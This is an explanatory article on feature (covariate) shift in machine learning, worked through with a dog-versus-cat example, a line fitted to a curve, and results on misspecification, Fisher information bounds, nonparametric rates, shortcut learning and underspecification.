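# Feature shift in machine learning: when the inputs met in deployment differ from those seen in training

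## What feature shift is: long-haired and short-haired dogs

Feature shift occurs when the inputs a machine-learning model receives in use differ from those it was trained on, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Statisticians call it covariate shift, where "covariate" means an input variable. It is one of several ways data can change between building a model and using it, and it can make a model with excellent test results fail badly even if its code has no mistakes.

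Take a program that sorts photographs into dogs and cats. Its developer trains it on equal numbers of each. Of the dogs in the training photographs, 95% have long hair. Of the cats, 10% do. The developer then installs the program in a place where only 10% of the dogs have long hair. The cats there look the same as before, and the two animals are still equally common. Out of every thousand photographs, the counts are:

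| Kind of animal | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haired dogs | 475 | 50 |
| Short-haired dogs | 25 | 450 |
| Long-haired cats | 50 | 50 |
| Short-haired cats | 450 | 450 |

Short-haired dogs were a curiosity in the training photographs. In deployment they are nearly half of everything the program has to sort.

### What a test set measures

Each photograph is an input, x, and its correct answer, "dog" or "cat", is the label, y. A feature is any part of the input that the model uses to predict the label. It might be coat length or ear shape in a photograph, or the age column in a table of hospital patients. The training set is the collection of labelled photographs from which the model learns. Learning here means that a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible.

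To measure the match, the developer needs a loss, which is a score for each answer, such as 0 for right and 1 for wrong. The average loss over a whole distribution of photographs is the model's risk. Nobody can photograph every dog and cat, so the developer uses the average over the available photographs, called the empirical risk. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual justification that, with enough examples, the empirical risk converges on the risk, so a model that minimises the empirical risk comes close to minimising the risk itself. This only works if the examples come from the distribution the developer cares about.

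A model can also do well on its training photographs by memorising them. Developers therefore hold back some labelled photographs and score the finished model on those. The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, defines test data as data kept out of training and used afterwards to estimate performance. A held-out test set reveals memorising but not the problem with the dogs, because the held-out photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs and contain the same proportion of short-haired dogs, 25 in every thousand.

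Suppose, for example, that the program misclassifies 2% of long-haired dogs, 2% of cats of either coat, and 60% of short-haired dogs. On a test set of a thousand photographs it makes about 35 mistakes, an error rate of 3.5%. In deployment it makes about 281 mistakes in a thousand, even though its error rate on each kind of animal is unchanged. A cruder program, which calls every long-haired animal a dog and every short-haired animal a cat, would be right 92.5% of the time on the test set and 50% of the time in deployment, the same as guessing at random.

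A careful developer might still notice a pattern by going through the 35 mistakes on the test set, because 15 of them are short-haired dogs. But 25 short-haired dogs are too few to give a precise error rate, most datasets don't record coat length, and nothing in the test set indicates that short-haired dogs are about to become common. If the original source had contained no short-haired dogs, the test set would have none either, and there would be no pattern to notice.

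*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a case from self-driving cars. A company trained a roadside detector using synthetic images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

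### Three ways for the data to change

Behind each column of the table stands a probability distribution, P(x, y), which gives how often each pairing of photograph and label turns up. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) is how often a given photograph turns up, and P(y|x) is the chance of each label given the photograph. In the other split, P(y) is how common each class is, and P(x|y) is the range of ways that dogs or cats look in photographs. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students have learned, distinguishes three kinds of shift by which of these factors changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, uses the same three.

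In feature shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. Tamang and colleagues illustrate it with a dog that sits on grass in the training data and turns up in deployment wearing a raincoat against a dark background. It is still a dog. For a fixed model, this has a simple consequence for the risk, which is a weighted average over all possible photographs:

risk = sum over x of P(x) · ℓ(x)

Here ℓ(x) is the expected loss on photograph x. It depends on the model's answer and on P(y|x), and feature shift changes neither; it changes only the weights P(x). In the example, the score falls only because weight moves from photographs the program handles well to photographs it handles badly. A shift towards easy photographs would improve the score.

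Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. The dog program would face label shift in a town with nine dogs to every cat, where 95% of dogs and 10% of cats still have long hair. A thousand photographs would include 855 long-haired dogs, 45 short-haired dogs, 10 long-haired cats and 90 short-haired cats. Dive into Deep Learning recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. In an epidemic, more people have the disease, but its symptoms stay the same.

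Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so that the same input has a new correct answer. Suppose an animal shelter uses the program to send each arrival to the dog wing or the cat wing, and the manager decides that very small dogs will now live with the cats. The correct answer for a given photograph of a chihuahua changes from the dog wing to the cat wing. Dive into Deep Learning describes an extreme case in which the correct label for every dog becomes "cat" and the correct label for every cat becomes "dog" overnight. Nobody could detect this change from the photographs alone, because they stay the same.

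Definitions of concept shift differ slightly. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* requires P(x) to stay the same while P(y|x) changes. Tamang and colleagues, who prefer the name "semantic shift", place no restriction on P(x), and they include the appearance of a new class, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats.

### Why the dogs are a case of feature shift

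Every photograph in the example keeps its correct label. Pictures of smooth-coated pointers are rare in training and more common in deployment, but their label is "dog" in both. Long-haired animals of both species fell from 525 photographs in a thousand to 100, so P(x) changed a lot. The example is not label shift, because dogs still make up half of the photographs and the change is in how the class "dog" looks.

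The argument assumes that a photograph is enough to determine which animal is in it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls this deterministic labelling, where each input has exactly one correct label, and contrasts it with stochastic labelling, where an input only makes some labels likelier than others. Suppose some photographs are so blurred that they show only that the animal is short-haired, and that blur affects dogs and cats equally. In training, 25 of the 475 short-haired animals were dogs, so the probability that a blurred short-haired animal was a dog was about 5%. In deployment, 450 of the 900 are dogs, so the probability is 50%. P(y|x) has therefore changed for these photographs, which is concept shift by the strict definition.

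The same thing would happen to clear photographs if the developer reduced each one to a measurement of coat length. The same change in the world can therefore be feature shift for a model that receives the whole picture and concept shift for a model that receives only one number from it. Whether a change counts as feature shift depends on what x contains. The dog example assumes that the photographs are clear and that the model receives all of each one.

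Whether P(y|x) stays the same when the inputs shift depends partly on whether the inputs cause the labels. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, gives an example in which they do: smoking habits as a predictor of lung cancer five years later. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but it doesn't change the risk for a person whose habits stay the same. P(y|x) therefore holds, and the shift is pure feature shift. In photographs the label causes the input, since an animal looks like a dog because it is one. Storkey warns that when the inputs do not cause the labels, an outside change will generally alter P(y|x) as well. P(y|x) holds in the dog example only because a clear photograph leaves no doubt about the label.

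When labels are deterministic, the same change can also be both feature shift and label shift. In the town with nine dogs to every cat, P(x) has changed and each clear photograph still has its old label, so the change meets both definitions. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes this overlap and adds that methods for label shift are then often the better choice, because they work with a short list of classes rather than whole images. *Distribution shift*, a set of lecture notes by Wong (2022), gives a move from 50% dogs to 90% dogs as an example under covariate shift. For clear photographs, this example is both covariate shift and label shift.

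### Rare dogs and missing dogs

In the example, the training set had some short-haired dogs, 25 in a thousand. Suppose it had none, because the photographs came from a club for collie owners. The program makes mistakes on short-haired dogs in both cases, but the gap in the data is different in kind, since short-haired dogs are rare in the first training set and absent from the second.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. When short-haired dogs are rare in the training source but not absent, the training and deployment distributions have the same support and differ in frequency. The training data contain a little evidence about short-haired dogs, and a developer can get more by gathering more photographs from the same source. If the source has no short-haired dogs, adding more photographs of collies will not help. The program's answer for a short-haired dog such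 as a pointer then depends on how it generalizes from other animals, and the developer can't use the training labels to check that generalization.

Wong's notes similarly distinguish subpopulation shift from domain shift. Subpopulation shift leaves the support unchanged but alters the proportions of the groups within it. Domain shift typically replaces the entire distribution, as when a model trained on photographs is used on clip art or paintings. Dive into Deep Learning describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the frame. The training set contained no such images.

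*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) makes the same distinction with traffic signs, using the example of a self-driving car intended for Europe. A rare European sign is part of the car's intended surroundings, but the model may fail to learn it because only a few training images show it. A Chinese sign is outside those surroundings. The makers owe the public a car that can handle the rare European sign, but for the Chinese sign, the most they can reasonably offer is a car that detects when it has left the conditions they designed it for.

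A finite sample can miss things that its source does produce. If short-haired dogs make up 2.5% of the photographs at the source, a training set of 100 photographs has about an 8% chance of containing none of them. A developer who finds no short-haired dogs in a small training set cannot tell from that alone whether the source never produces them or the sample missed them by chance.

### Where the change comes from

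Biased sampling is probably the easiest cause of shift to introduce by accident. The collie club is one example, and handwriting data is a subtler one. Storkey points out that people who clean such data throw out illegible characters, and some letters are illegible more often than others. The result is feature shift if an example's chance of being included depends only on the input. If it also depends on the label, Storkey classes it separately as sample selection bias, because P(y|x) in the sample may differ from P(y|x) in the world.

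Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that ran into this problem while developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Healthy older men were harder to find than patients, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or other differences unrelated to the disease. The textbook calls this extreme covariate shift, but that label is correct only if a blood sample is enough to settle the diagnosis. Otherwise, the sampling has also changed the probability of disease for a given blood result. In the company's data, every sample with an older man's hormone levels came from a sick person, but many such samples would come from healthy people when the test is used.

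A new place or population causes the shift in the dog example. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of a working group at the UK medicines regulator, describes a hypothetical program that detects early signs of Alzheimer's disease from speech. Its developers train it on native English speakers from one region. When doctors use it across the country, on people with other accents and dialects, it starts to flag healthy people as impaired. In Wong's example, people in one location photograph dogs outdoors and cats indoors, while in another they photograph both outdoors.

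Feature shift can also happen over time in the same place, as when fashions in dog breeds change. Dive into Deep Learning mentions an advertising model whose owners did not update it when the iPad came out, and a shop's recommendation system that kept offering Santa hats long after Christmas. Hodge and colleagues give the shortest-term example, a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

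Changes in the sensor are harder to notice because the world in front of it has not changed. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a study of an AI system for breast-cancer screening in which a software update to the mammography machines tripled the rate at which the system recalled women for further examination, even though the AI model was unchanged. In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts dangerously low blood sugar from a wearable glucose monitor. They simulated changes in both the wearers' behaviour and the device's accuracy, since either can alter the readings that reach the model.

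Sensor changes do not always fit the strict definition. Hodge and colleagues list, among the causes of covariate shift, a software module that treats temperatures as Celsius when the rest of the system treats them as Fahrenheit. A reading of 40 is a heatwave in Celsius and close to freezing in Fahrenheit, so the correct answer for the same input has changed. Storkey classes such cases separately as domain shift, in which an underlying quantity keeps its relation to the label but the way it is recorded changes. A sensor change produces feature shift alone when each recorded input keeps its correct label, as when a blurrier camera softens the outlines of dogs that are still plainly dogs.

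### One name for several things, and several names for one

The term covariate shift goes back to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. It is the most consistently used of the names, though some writers apply it to any change in P(x) without checking that P(y|x) has stayed the same. Tamang and colleagues treat "covariate" and "feature" as interchangeable in this context and put both words in one heading. Dataset shift and distribution shift are broader terms that cover any change in P(x, y).

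"Data drift" needs care because sources define it differently. In the FDA glossary, it means a change over time in the input data that a deployed model receives, with no condition on the labels. Rotalinti and colleagues count covariate drift and target drift (their name for a change in P(y)) as data drift, and put concept drift under "model drift". Leung and colleagues use data drift for all three. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) defines it as underperformance caused by a mismatch between development data and deployment data, and divides it into temporal drift and setting drift. Under that definition, a change in the inputs that doesn't reduce performance is not drift. A hospital that buys a "data drift monitor" should therefore ask which of these the product detects.

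"Domain shift" has at least two meanings. Storkey uses it for a change in the system of measurement, and Wong uses it for a move from one whole domain of data to another.

"Feature shift" has a separate use in federated learning, a method by which several sites, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term there for clients whose inputs differ. For example, hospitals may treat much the same cancers but have different scanners, so their images vary in brightness and contrast. This mismatch is between clients during training, whereas in the dog example it is between training and use. *FedBN* defines two kinds of feature shift. The first is ordinary covariate shift, in which P(x) differs between clients but P(y|x) is the same. In the second, P(x|y) differs between clients but P(y) is the same. The dog example also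 fits this second pattern, because the number of dogs stays the same but their appearance changes. Li and colleagues call the second kind "concept shift", a term that elsewhere means a change in P(y|x).

Researchers who work with tables of data use the term differently again. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) use "feature shift" to mean a change in which columns exist, and their benchmark, *TabFSBench*, tests models on tables with missing columns. For example, if a weather station loses a sensor, the forecasting model must do without that column or fill it with a stand-in value. They reserve "distribution shift" for cases where the columns stay the same but the values in them change. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) also works column by column, but aims to find the features responsible for a difference between two datasets. In the dog example, no column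 is missing, since the photographs are complete and only the dogs' hair is shorter.

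## Why the best fit depends on where the training data lie

P(x) affects which model the developer ends up with, as well as which photographs the finished dog-versus-cat program receives. Training minimises the average loss over the training photographs, so errors on a common kind of photograph raise that average more than errors on a rare kind. If no available model is right about everything, training favours one that is right about the common photographs.

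Suppose the developer can install only one of two simple rules. The coat rule, the cruder program from earlier, uses only coat length and scores 92.5% in training but 50% in deployment. The snout rule uses muzzle length and is right for 90% of each of the four kinds of animal, so it scores 90% in both. The developer installs the coat rule because it scores higher on the training photographs, but the snout rule would have scored higher on the mix of animals met in deployment.

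A model family is the set of models that training can choose from. A family is well-specified if it contains the true relation between input and label, and misspecified otherwise. The developer's family of two rules is misspecified because both rules are sometimes wrong. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) defines a correctly specified model as one that can match the truth on both the training inputs and the deployment inputs. A straight-line model can fail this condition even if the relation is straight over most of the training data, because the relation may bend elsewhere.

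### A straight line fitted to a curve

A numerical example shows how far the fit can move. The input x is a number between 0 and 2, and the correct answer is y = x². Braking distance roughly follows this pattern, since doubling a car's speed quadruples it. In the training data, 90% of the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and 10% lie between 1 and 2, spread evenly within each range. In deployment the shares swap, as if the training data came mostly from town driving and the customers drove mostly on motorways. The rule y = x² holds in both training and deployment, so this is pure feature shift.

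The model is a straight line, y = ax + b. Training picks the a and b with the smallest mean squared error, and for a line there is an exact formula:

a = (mean of xy − mean of x × mean of y) / (mean of x² − square of the mean of x)

b = mean of y − a × mean of x

Every term on the right is an average over the inputs, so a and b depend on where the inputs lie. In the training data the mean of x is 0.6, the mean of y is 0.533 and the mean of xy is 0.6. That gives a = 0.28 / 0.173, or about 1.62, and b = −0.44. In deployment the same three means are 1.4, 2.133 and 3.4, and the best line has a = 0.413 / 0.173, or about 2.38, and b = −1.21.

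The mean squared errors of these two lines, and of a third line fitted to equal shares of both ranges, are:

| Line | Inputs in 0 to 1 | Inputs in 1 to 2 | Training mix | Deployment mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for training, 1.62x − 0.44 | 0.039 | 0.285 | 0.063 | 0.260 |
| Best for equal shares, 2x − 0.67 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Best for deployment, 2.38x − 1.21 | 0.285 | 0.039 | 0.260 | 0.063 |

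The line fitted to the training data follows the curve closely where nine-tenths of the training inputs lie, but poorly elsewhere. At x = 2, the line predicts 2.79, while the true value is 4. In deployment, the line's error is about four times what the developer measured on held-out data.

Of that error, 0.063 would remain even with the best possible line for the deployment mix, because no straight line can match a curve everywhere. The other 0.197 comes from fitting the line to the wrong mix. More training data from the same source would not remove it, because the fitted line would only get closer to 1.62x − 0.44, which is the best line for the training mix rather than the deployment mix.

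Adding an x² term to the model removes the problem. The family y = ax² + bx + c includes the true function, y = x², and training gives a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 whether 90% or 10% of the inputs lie in the lower range.

### Why a well-specified model escapes

The general result behind this example comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) and concerns maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a statistical model. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. In practice, this means minimising the average of −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the observed label. Least squares is the special case in which y equals the model's prediction plus normally distributed noise of constant variance.

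If the family is misspecified, ordinary maximum likelihood converges to the member closest to the truth on average over the training inputs. That member can be far from the one closest over the deployment inputs. Shimodaira showed that weighting each training example by the ratio of its deployment density to its training density makes the fit converge to the member closest over the deployment inputs. If the family is well-specified, ordinary maximum likelihood converges to the truth without this weighting, and Shimodaira showed that equal weights are then best in large samples.

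There is a short proof of the well-specified case in the slides of a course on transfer learning, Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*. Take a single input x. Let θ* be the true parameters and θ any others. The difference in their expected loss at x is

E[−log p_θ(y|x)] − E[−log p_θ*(y|x)] = KL(p_θ* ‖ p_θ) ≥ 0

The quantity on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the true parameters do at least as well as any others at every input, and therefore also in any weighted average over inputs.

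No straight line has this property for y = x². The line 1.62x − 0.44 is closer to the curve at some inputs and 2.38x − 1.21 is closer at others, so which line fits better overall depends on how often each input occurs.

The proof does not rule out other parameters with the same training risk as θ*, since some might match the truth on every training input and differ from it elsewhere. Feng and Tian therefore add a curvature condition, which requires the training risk to rise when the parameters move away from θ* in any direction. This condition can fail when some inputs are wholly absent from the training data, a case covered in the next section.

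Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that covariate shift matters for learning a model's parameters only when the model is misspecified. This is true of the parameters the fit converges to with unlimited data. It is misleading when data are limited, because a shift can then make the fit much less accurate even if the model is correctly specified.

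### What the shift costs when the model is right

How expensive depends on two things: how precisely the training data determine each parameter, and how much an error in that parameter matters in deployment. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, combined the two in one formula. It bounds the excess risk, which is the model's risk in deployment minus the lowest risk any member of the family could have there:

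excess risk is of order Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of labelled training examples. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, with one row and one column for each parameter. Fisher information is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, averaged over inputs and labels and taken at the true parameter values. It describes how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from those values. I_S averages over training inputs. Where it is large, a small error in a parameter would make the fit to the training data noticeably worse, so the data determine that parameter precisely. I_T averages over deployment inputs, and where it is large, a small error raises the deployment loss noticeably. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

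For linear regression these matrices are simple. Take two features that average zero and do not correlate with each other, and let the noise in y have variance 1. The Fisher information is then a diagonal matrix containing the variances of the two features. Suppose they are 1 and 0.01 in training, so the second feature hardly varies, and 1 and 1 in deployment. Then

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) = 1/1 + 1/0.01 = 101

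Without any shift the trace would be 2.

With 1,000 training examples, the estimate of the first coefficient has a variance of about 1/1,000, or 0.001. The estimate of the second has a variance of about 1/(1,000 × 0.01), or 0.1, because that feature varies so little in the training data. In deployment both features vary fully, and the errors in the two coefficients add 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101 to the mean squared error. On a held-out test set they add only about 0.002, because the second feature barely varies there. To reduce the deployment figure to 0.002, the developer would need roughly 50,000 training examples, about 50 times as many.

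The effect of a shift on excess risk depends on the shift's direction. If both features had variance 1 in training and the second had variance 0.01 in deployment, the trace would be 1.01, and the shift would roughly halve the excess risk.

A shift along a feature unrelated to the label can also increase error. Ge and colleagues work through logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no labels, with d features. They move the deployment inputs a distance r in a direction that does not affect the label. This makes the trace of order d + r². The model is fitted without the information that this direction is irrelevant, so it has a small accidental coefficient there, and the shift multiplies the resulting error by r.

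Ge and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better than ordinary maximum likelihood under the minimax standard, which compares methods by their worst result over a set of possible true models. Once n is large enough, every method has a worst-case excess risk of at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n). Maximum likelihood comes within a constant and a logarithmic factor of this bound without using any information about the deployment inputs. The 50-fold increase in excess risk in the two-feature example therefore comes from the limited information in the training data, and a cleverer fitting method would not avoid it.

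The theorem needs a smooth loss with a single lowest point, positive Fisher information in every direction, and a large enough sample. In Ge and colleagues' linear example with d features, the required sample size grows from about d when the shift in the mean is small to about d³ when it is large. For 100 features, ignoring constants, that is an increase from a hundred examples to a million.

With less training data, ordinary maximum likelihood can lose its advantage. In the two-feature example, 50 training examples leave the second coefficient with a variance of about 2. If the developer knows that the true coefficient is no larger than 1, setting it to zero adds at most 1 to the deployment error, whereas estimating it adds about 2. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, derived the best method for linear regression with any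 number of features when the true coefficients have a known limit on their size. The method takes the best estimate for the training distribution and applies a linear correction that adds some bias but reduces variance. The correction depends on how the features vary in deployment, so knowing the deployment inputs helps here even though the model is right, unlike in the setting of Ge and colleagues.

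### Flexible models can be misspecified too

One response is to use a model flexible enough to represent any plausible truth. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. Sugiyama and colleagues had already answered a version of this argument in 2008, pointing out that very complex models have high variance, so in practice the developer must choose one that is complex enough but not too complex. Developers usually choose by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and scores each candidate on it. Under feature shift, those scores have the same defect as any other test on training data. In the braking example, they would give the motorway range a weight of only 10%, so a straight line might look good enough.

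In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a model is flexible but still cannot represent the true function. They used kernel ridge regression, which combines functions centred on the training examples and penalises rough predictions. A function called the kernel determines the family of functions the model can fit. Some kernels give straight lines or polynomials, and others give families of unlimited flexibility.

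They proved that the fitted function converges to the member of the family closest to the truth over the training inputs. This extends Shimodaira's result to a much larger class of models. Families that can fail in this way include a standard mathematical approximation of finite-width neural networks, and additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature and so cannot represent interactions between features. Even an additive model with thousands of adjustable curves can be as misspecified as a straight line if the truth depends on such an interaction.

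With unlimited data, some kernels avoid this dependence on where the training inputs lie. The Gaussian kernel is universal, meaning that its functions can come as close as desired to any reasonable true function, so the fit need not settle on a wrong one. With limited data, the location of the training inputs can still matter, as a small simulation by Gogolashvili and colleagues shows. Their training inputs centre on 0 and their deployment inputs on 1.5. When the true function was smooth, an ordinary fit with a Gaussian kernel did slightly better than one with importance weights. They then used a function that is close to 0 for x between −1 and 1 and jumps almost to 1 outside that range. The Gaussian kernel's smooth functions approximate such a jump poorly, and the weighted fit did better. Only about 8% of the training inputs lie above 1, compared with 82% of the deployment inputs, so errors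 there had little effect on the ordinary fit.

"Misspecified" therefore covers two different situations. In the first, nothing in the model family comes close to the true function, as when a straight line is fitted to x². In the second, the true function is outside the family, but the fit can get closer to it as the amount of data grows, as when a Gaussian kernel is used to fit a sharp jump. Liu and Guo (2025) analysed the second situation in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*. They showed that with importance weights, and under conditions on how severe the shift is, the fit still converges to the true function, though more slowly when that function is rougher.

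Language models provide a different kind of evidence about limited capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies and tested whether the models could complete facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up between 10% and 25% of the training text. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. When the researchers kept the share at 20% and trained for much longer, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, accuracy still stayed near zero.

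Their explanation resembles the one for the table of straight lines. A model with limited capacity lowers its average loss most by using that capacity where it reduces loss the most, which for a small model is on the web text. But the line gets gradually worse on a range of inputs as that range becomes rarer, whereas these models went from learning most of the biographies to learning almost none over a narrow range of shares. Gu and colleagues did not set out to study feature shift, but if users of the 70-million-parameter model asked mainly about the people in the biographies, it would fail on nearly every question, even though every answer had appeared thousands of times in its training data. That model is tiny by current standards, and larger models learned the biographies at smaller shares, which supports the case for flexible models. However, models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters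 showed the same sudden change.

### Learning without a formula

Nonparametric methods assume no formula for the relationship between inputs and labels. The simplest is nearest neighbours, which predicts y at a new input by averaging the labels of the most similar training examples. It assumes only that similar inputs have similar labels. If that holds, its predictions approach the truth given enough nearby data, so feature shift harms it only when new inputs fall where there are few training examples.

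Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, measures that damage. Let p(x) be the density of training inputs at x. The squared error there shrinks roughly as

(n × p(x))^(−r)

so n × p(x) acts as a local sample size. The exponent r depends on the smoothness of the truth and on the number of features. For one feature and a truth whose slope never exceeds some limit, r is 2/3. Averaging over the deployment inputs leads to a quantity that Zamolodtchikov calls the transfer function:

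T(γ) = average over deployment inputs of p(x)^(−γ)

It is large when many deployment inputs fall where training inputs are rare.

In the braking example, the training density is 0.9 in the lower range and 0.1 in the upper range. With γ = 2/3, the transfer function is about 1.4 if deployment has the same mix as training and about 4.3 if the shares swap. The error bound for nearest neighbours is therefore three times as high after the shift, and the developer would need about five times as much data to bring it back down. The straight line has an error of 0.26 however much data the developer collects.

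When inputs have no upper limit, the loss can be much worse, because the transfer function may become infinite once γ passes a value γ*. If γ* is smaller than r, the error falls only as n^(−γ*), ignoring logarithmic factors. In one of Zamolodtchikov's examples, the inputs follow exponential distributions, in which large values get steadily rarer, and γ* is the training mean divided by the deployment mean. If the training inputs average 0.25 and the deployment inputs average 1, γ* is 1/4. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 10,000 times as much data, compared with about 32 times as much without a shift. A milder shift, from a training mean of 0.8 to a deployment mean of 1, leaves the exponent at 2/3.

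The shift hurts nearest neighbours more than it hurts a model with the correct formula, because such a model can apply what it learns in one region to another, while nearest neighbours needs examples from each region. In the two-feature regression, the shift multiplied the amount of data needed by about 50, whatever the target accuracy. In the exponential example, the multiple grows as the target gets stricter.

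A few labelled examples from deployment can then reduce the error considerably. In the exponential case with γ* = 1/4, for example, Zamolodchtikov's formulas, without constants and logarithms, give an error of 0.10 from 10,000 training examples alone, 0.046 from 100 labelled deployment examples alone, and 0.028 from both together. The training examples cover the common small values well, and the deployment examples cover some of the rest.

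### What a correct fit guarantees

A model is correctly fitted if training found the model in its family with the lowest average loss on the training distribution, or came close to it. With enough data, this guarantees a good score on more data from the same distribution. The guarantee extends to deployment if the family contains the true relationship between inputs and outputs for deployment inputs as well as training inputs, the training data determine every parameter that matters in deployment, and the sample is large enough to include sufficient examples of deployment inputs that were rare in training. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data provides only weak evidence about whether these conditions hold.

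Developers can partly check the first of these conditions before deployment by fitting the same family separately to different regions of the training data. If the family is well-specified, the fits should agree apart from noise. In the braking example, a line fitted only to inputs below 1 has a slope of 1, while one fitted only to inputs above 1 has a slope of 3. In a large sample, noise would not explain that gap. For a neural network, the developer would compare predictions instead, because individual parameters mean little. The check needs a reasonable number of examples from the rare region, which the training data often lack.

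In the dog example, an image classifier with a 60% error rate on short-haired dogs could have either problem. It might lack the capacity to represent the difference between a pointer and a cat along with everything else it has to represent, or it might have seen too few pointers. The theorems of Ge and colleagues can't be used to tell which, because they assume the loss has one lowest point, and a neural network's loss generally has many. The developer can learn more by training the classifier on more photographs from the original source. Ten thousand would contain about 250 short-haired dogs, compared with 25 in the first thousand. If the error rate on short-haired dogs falls steadily as the collection grows, the classifier had too few examples. If it levels off well above the error rate for the other animals, more photographs in the same proportions are unlikely to help, and the developer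 needs a different model or a different mix of photographs.

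## Unseen inputs and shortcuts: when the training data do not settle the answer

Fitting the training data more closely cannot help a model with kinds of animals that the data lack. Every dog in the collie club's collection has long hair, so two different rules can both score 100% on it and on any test set from the same source. The first rule judges the whole animal. The second gives the same answers except that it calls every short-haired animal a cat. In deployment, 450 animals in a thousand are short-haired dogs, and the second rule is wrong about all of them.

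The number of such rules is unlimited, because a rule can give any answer to photographs that never occur in training without changing its training score. The learning method still has to return one rule, and which one it returns depends on its inductive bias, the preferences built into its design.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could therefore classify every training picture correctly by shape, by location or by counting white pixels. Theirs learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters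 across the whole picture, could not have used location, so it would have learned a different rule from the same data.

### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with nearly the same risk on the training distribution. Their simplest case is an epidemic forecast. The model has two parameters: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The standard equations give very different epidemics for the same early growth of 0.2 a day:

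| Days infectious, D | Transmission rate, β | Early growth, β − 1/D | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30% |

In the simulations of D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting program started. The model was well-specified, since they had generated the data from it, but it did not meet Feng and Tian's curvature condition, because β and D can change together without changing the training risk. The two-feature regression would fail in the same way if its second feature had a variance of 0 in training instead of 0.01. The trace in Ge and colleagues' bound would then be infinite, and no number of training examples would reduce the error.

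Neural networks have far more parameters and far more ways to fit the training data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's random starting values and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test set they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so most copies scored between roughly 15% and 25%. A copy's score on the ordinary test set barely predicted its score on the pixelated photographs.

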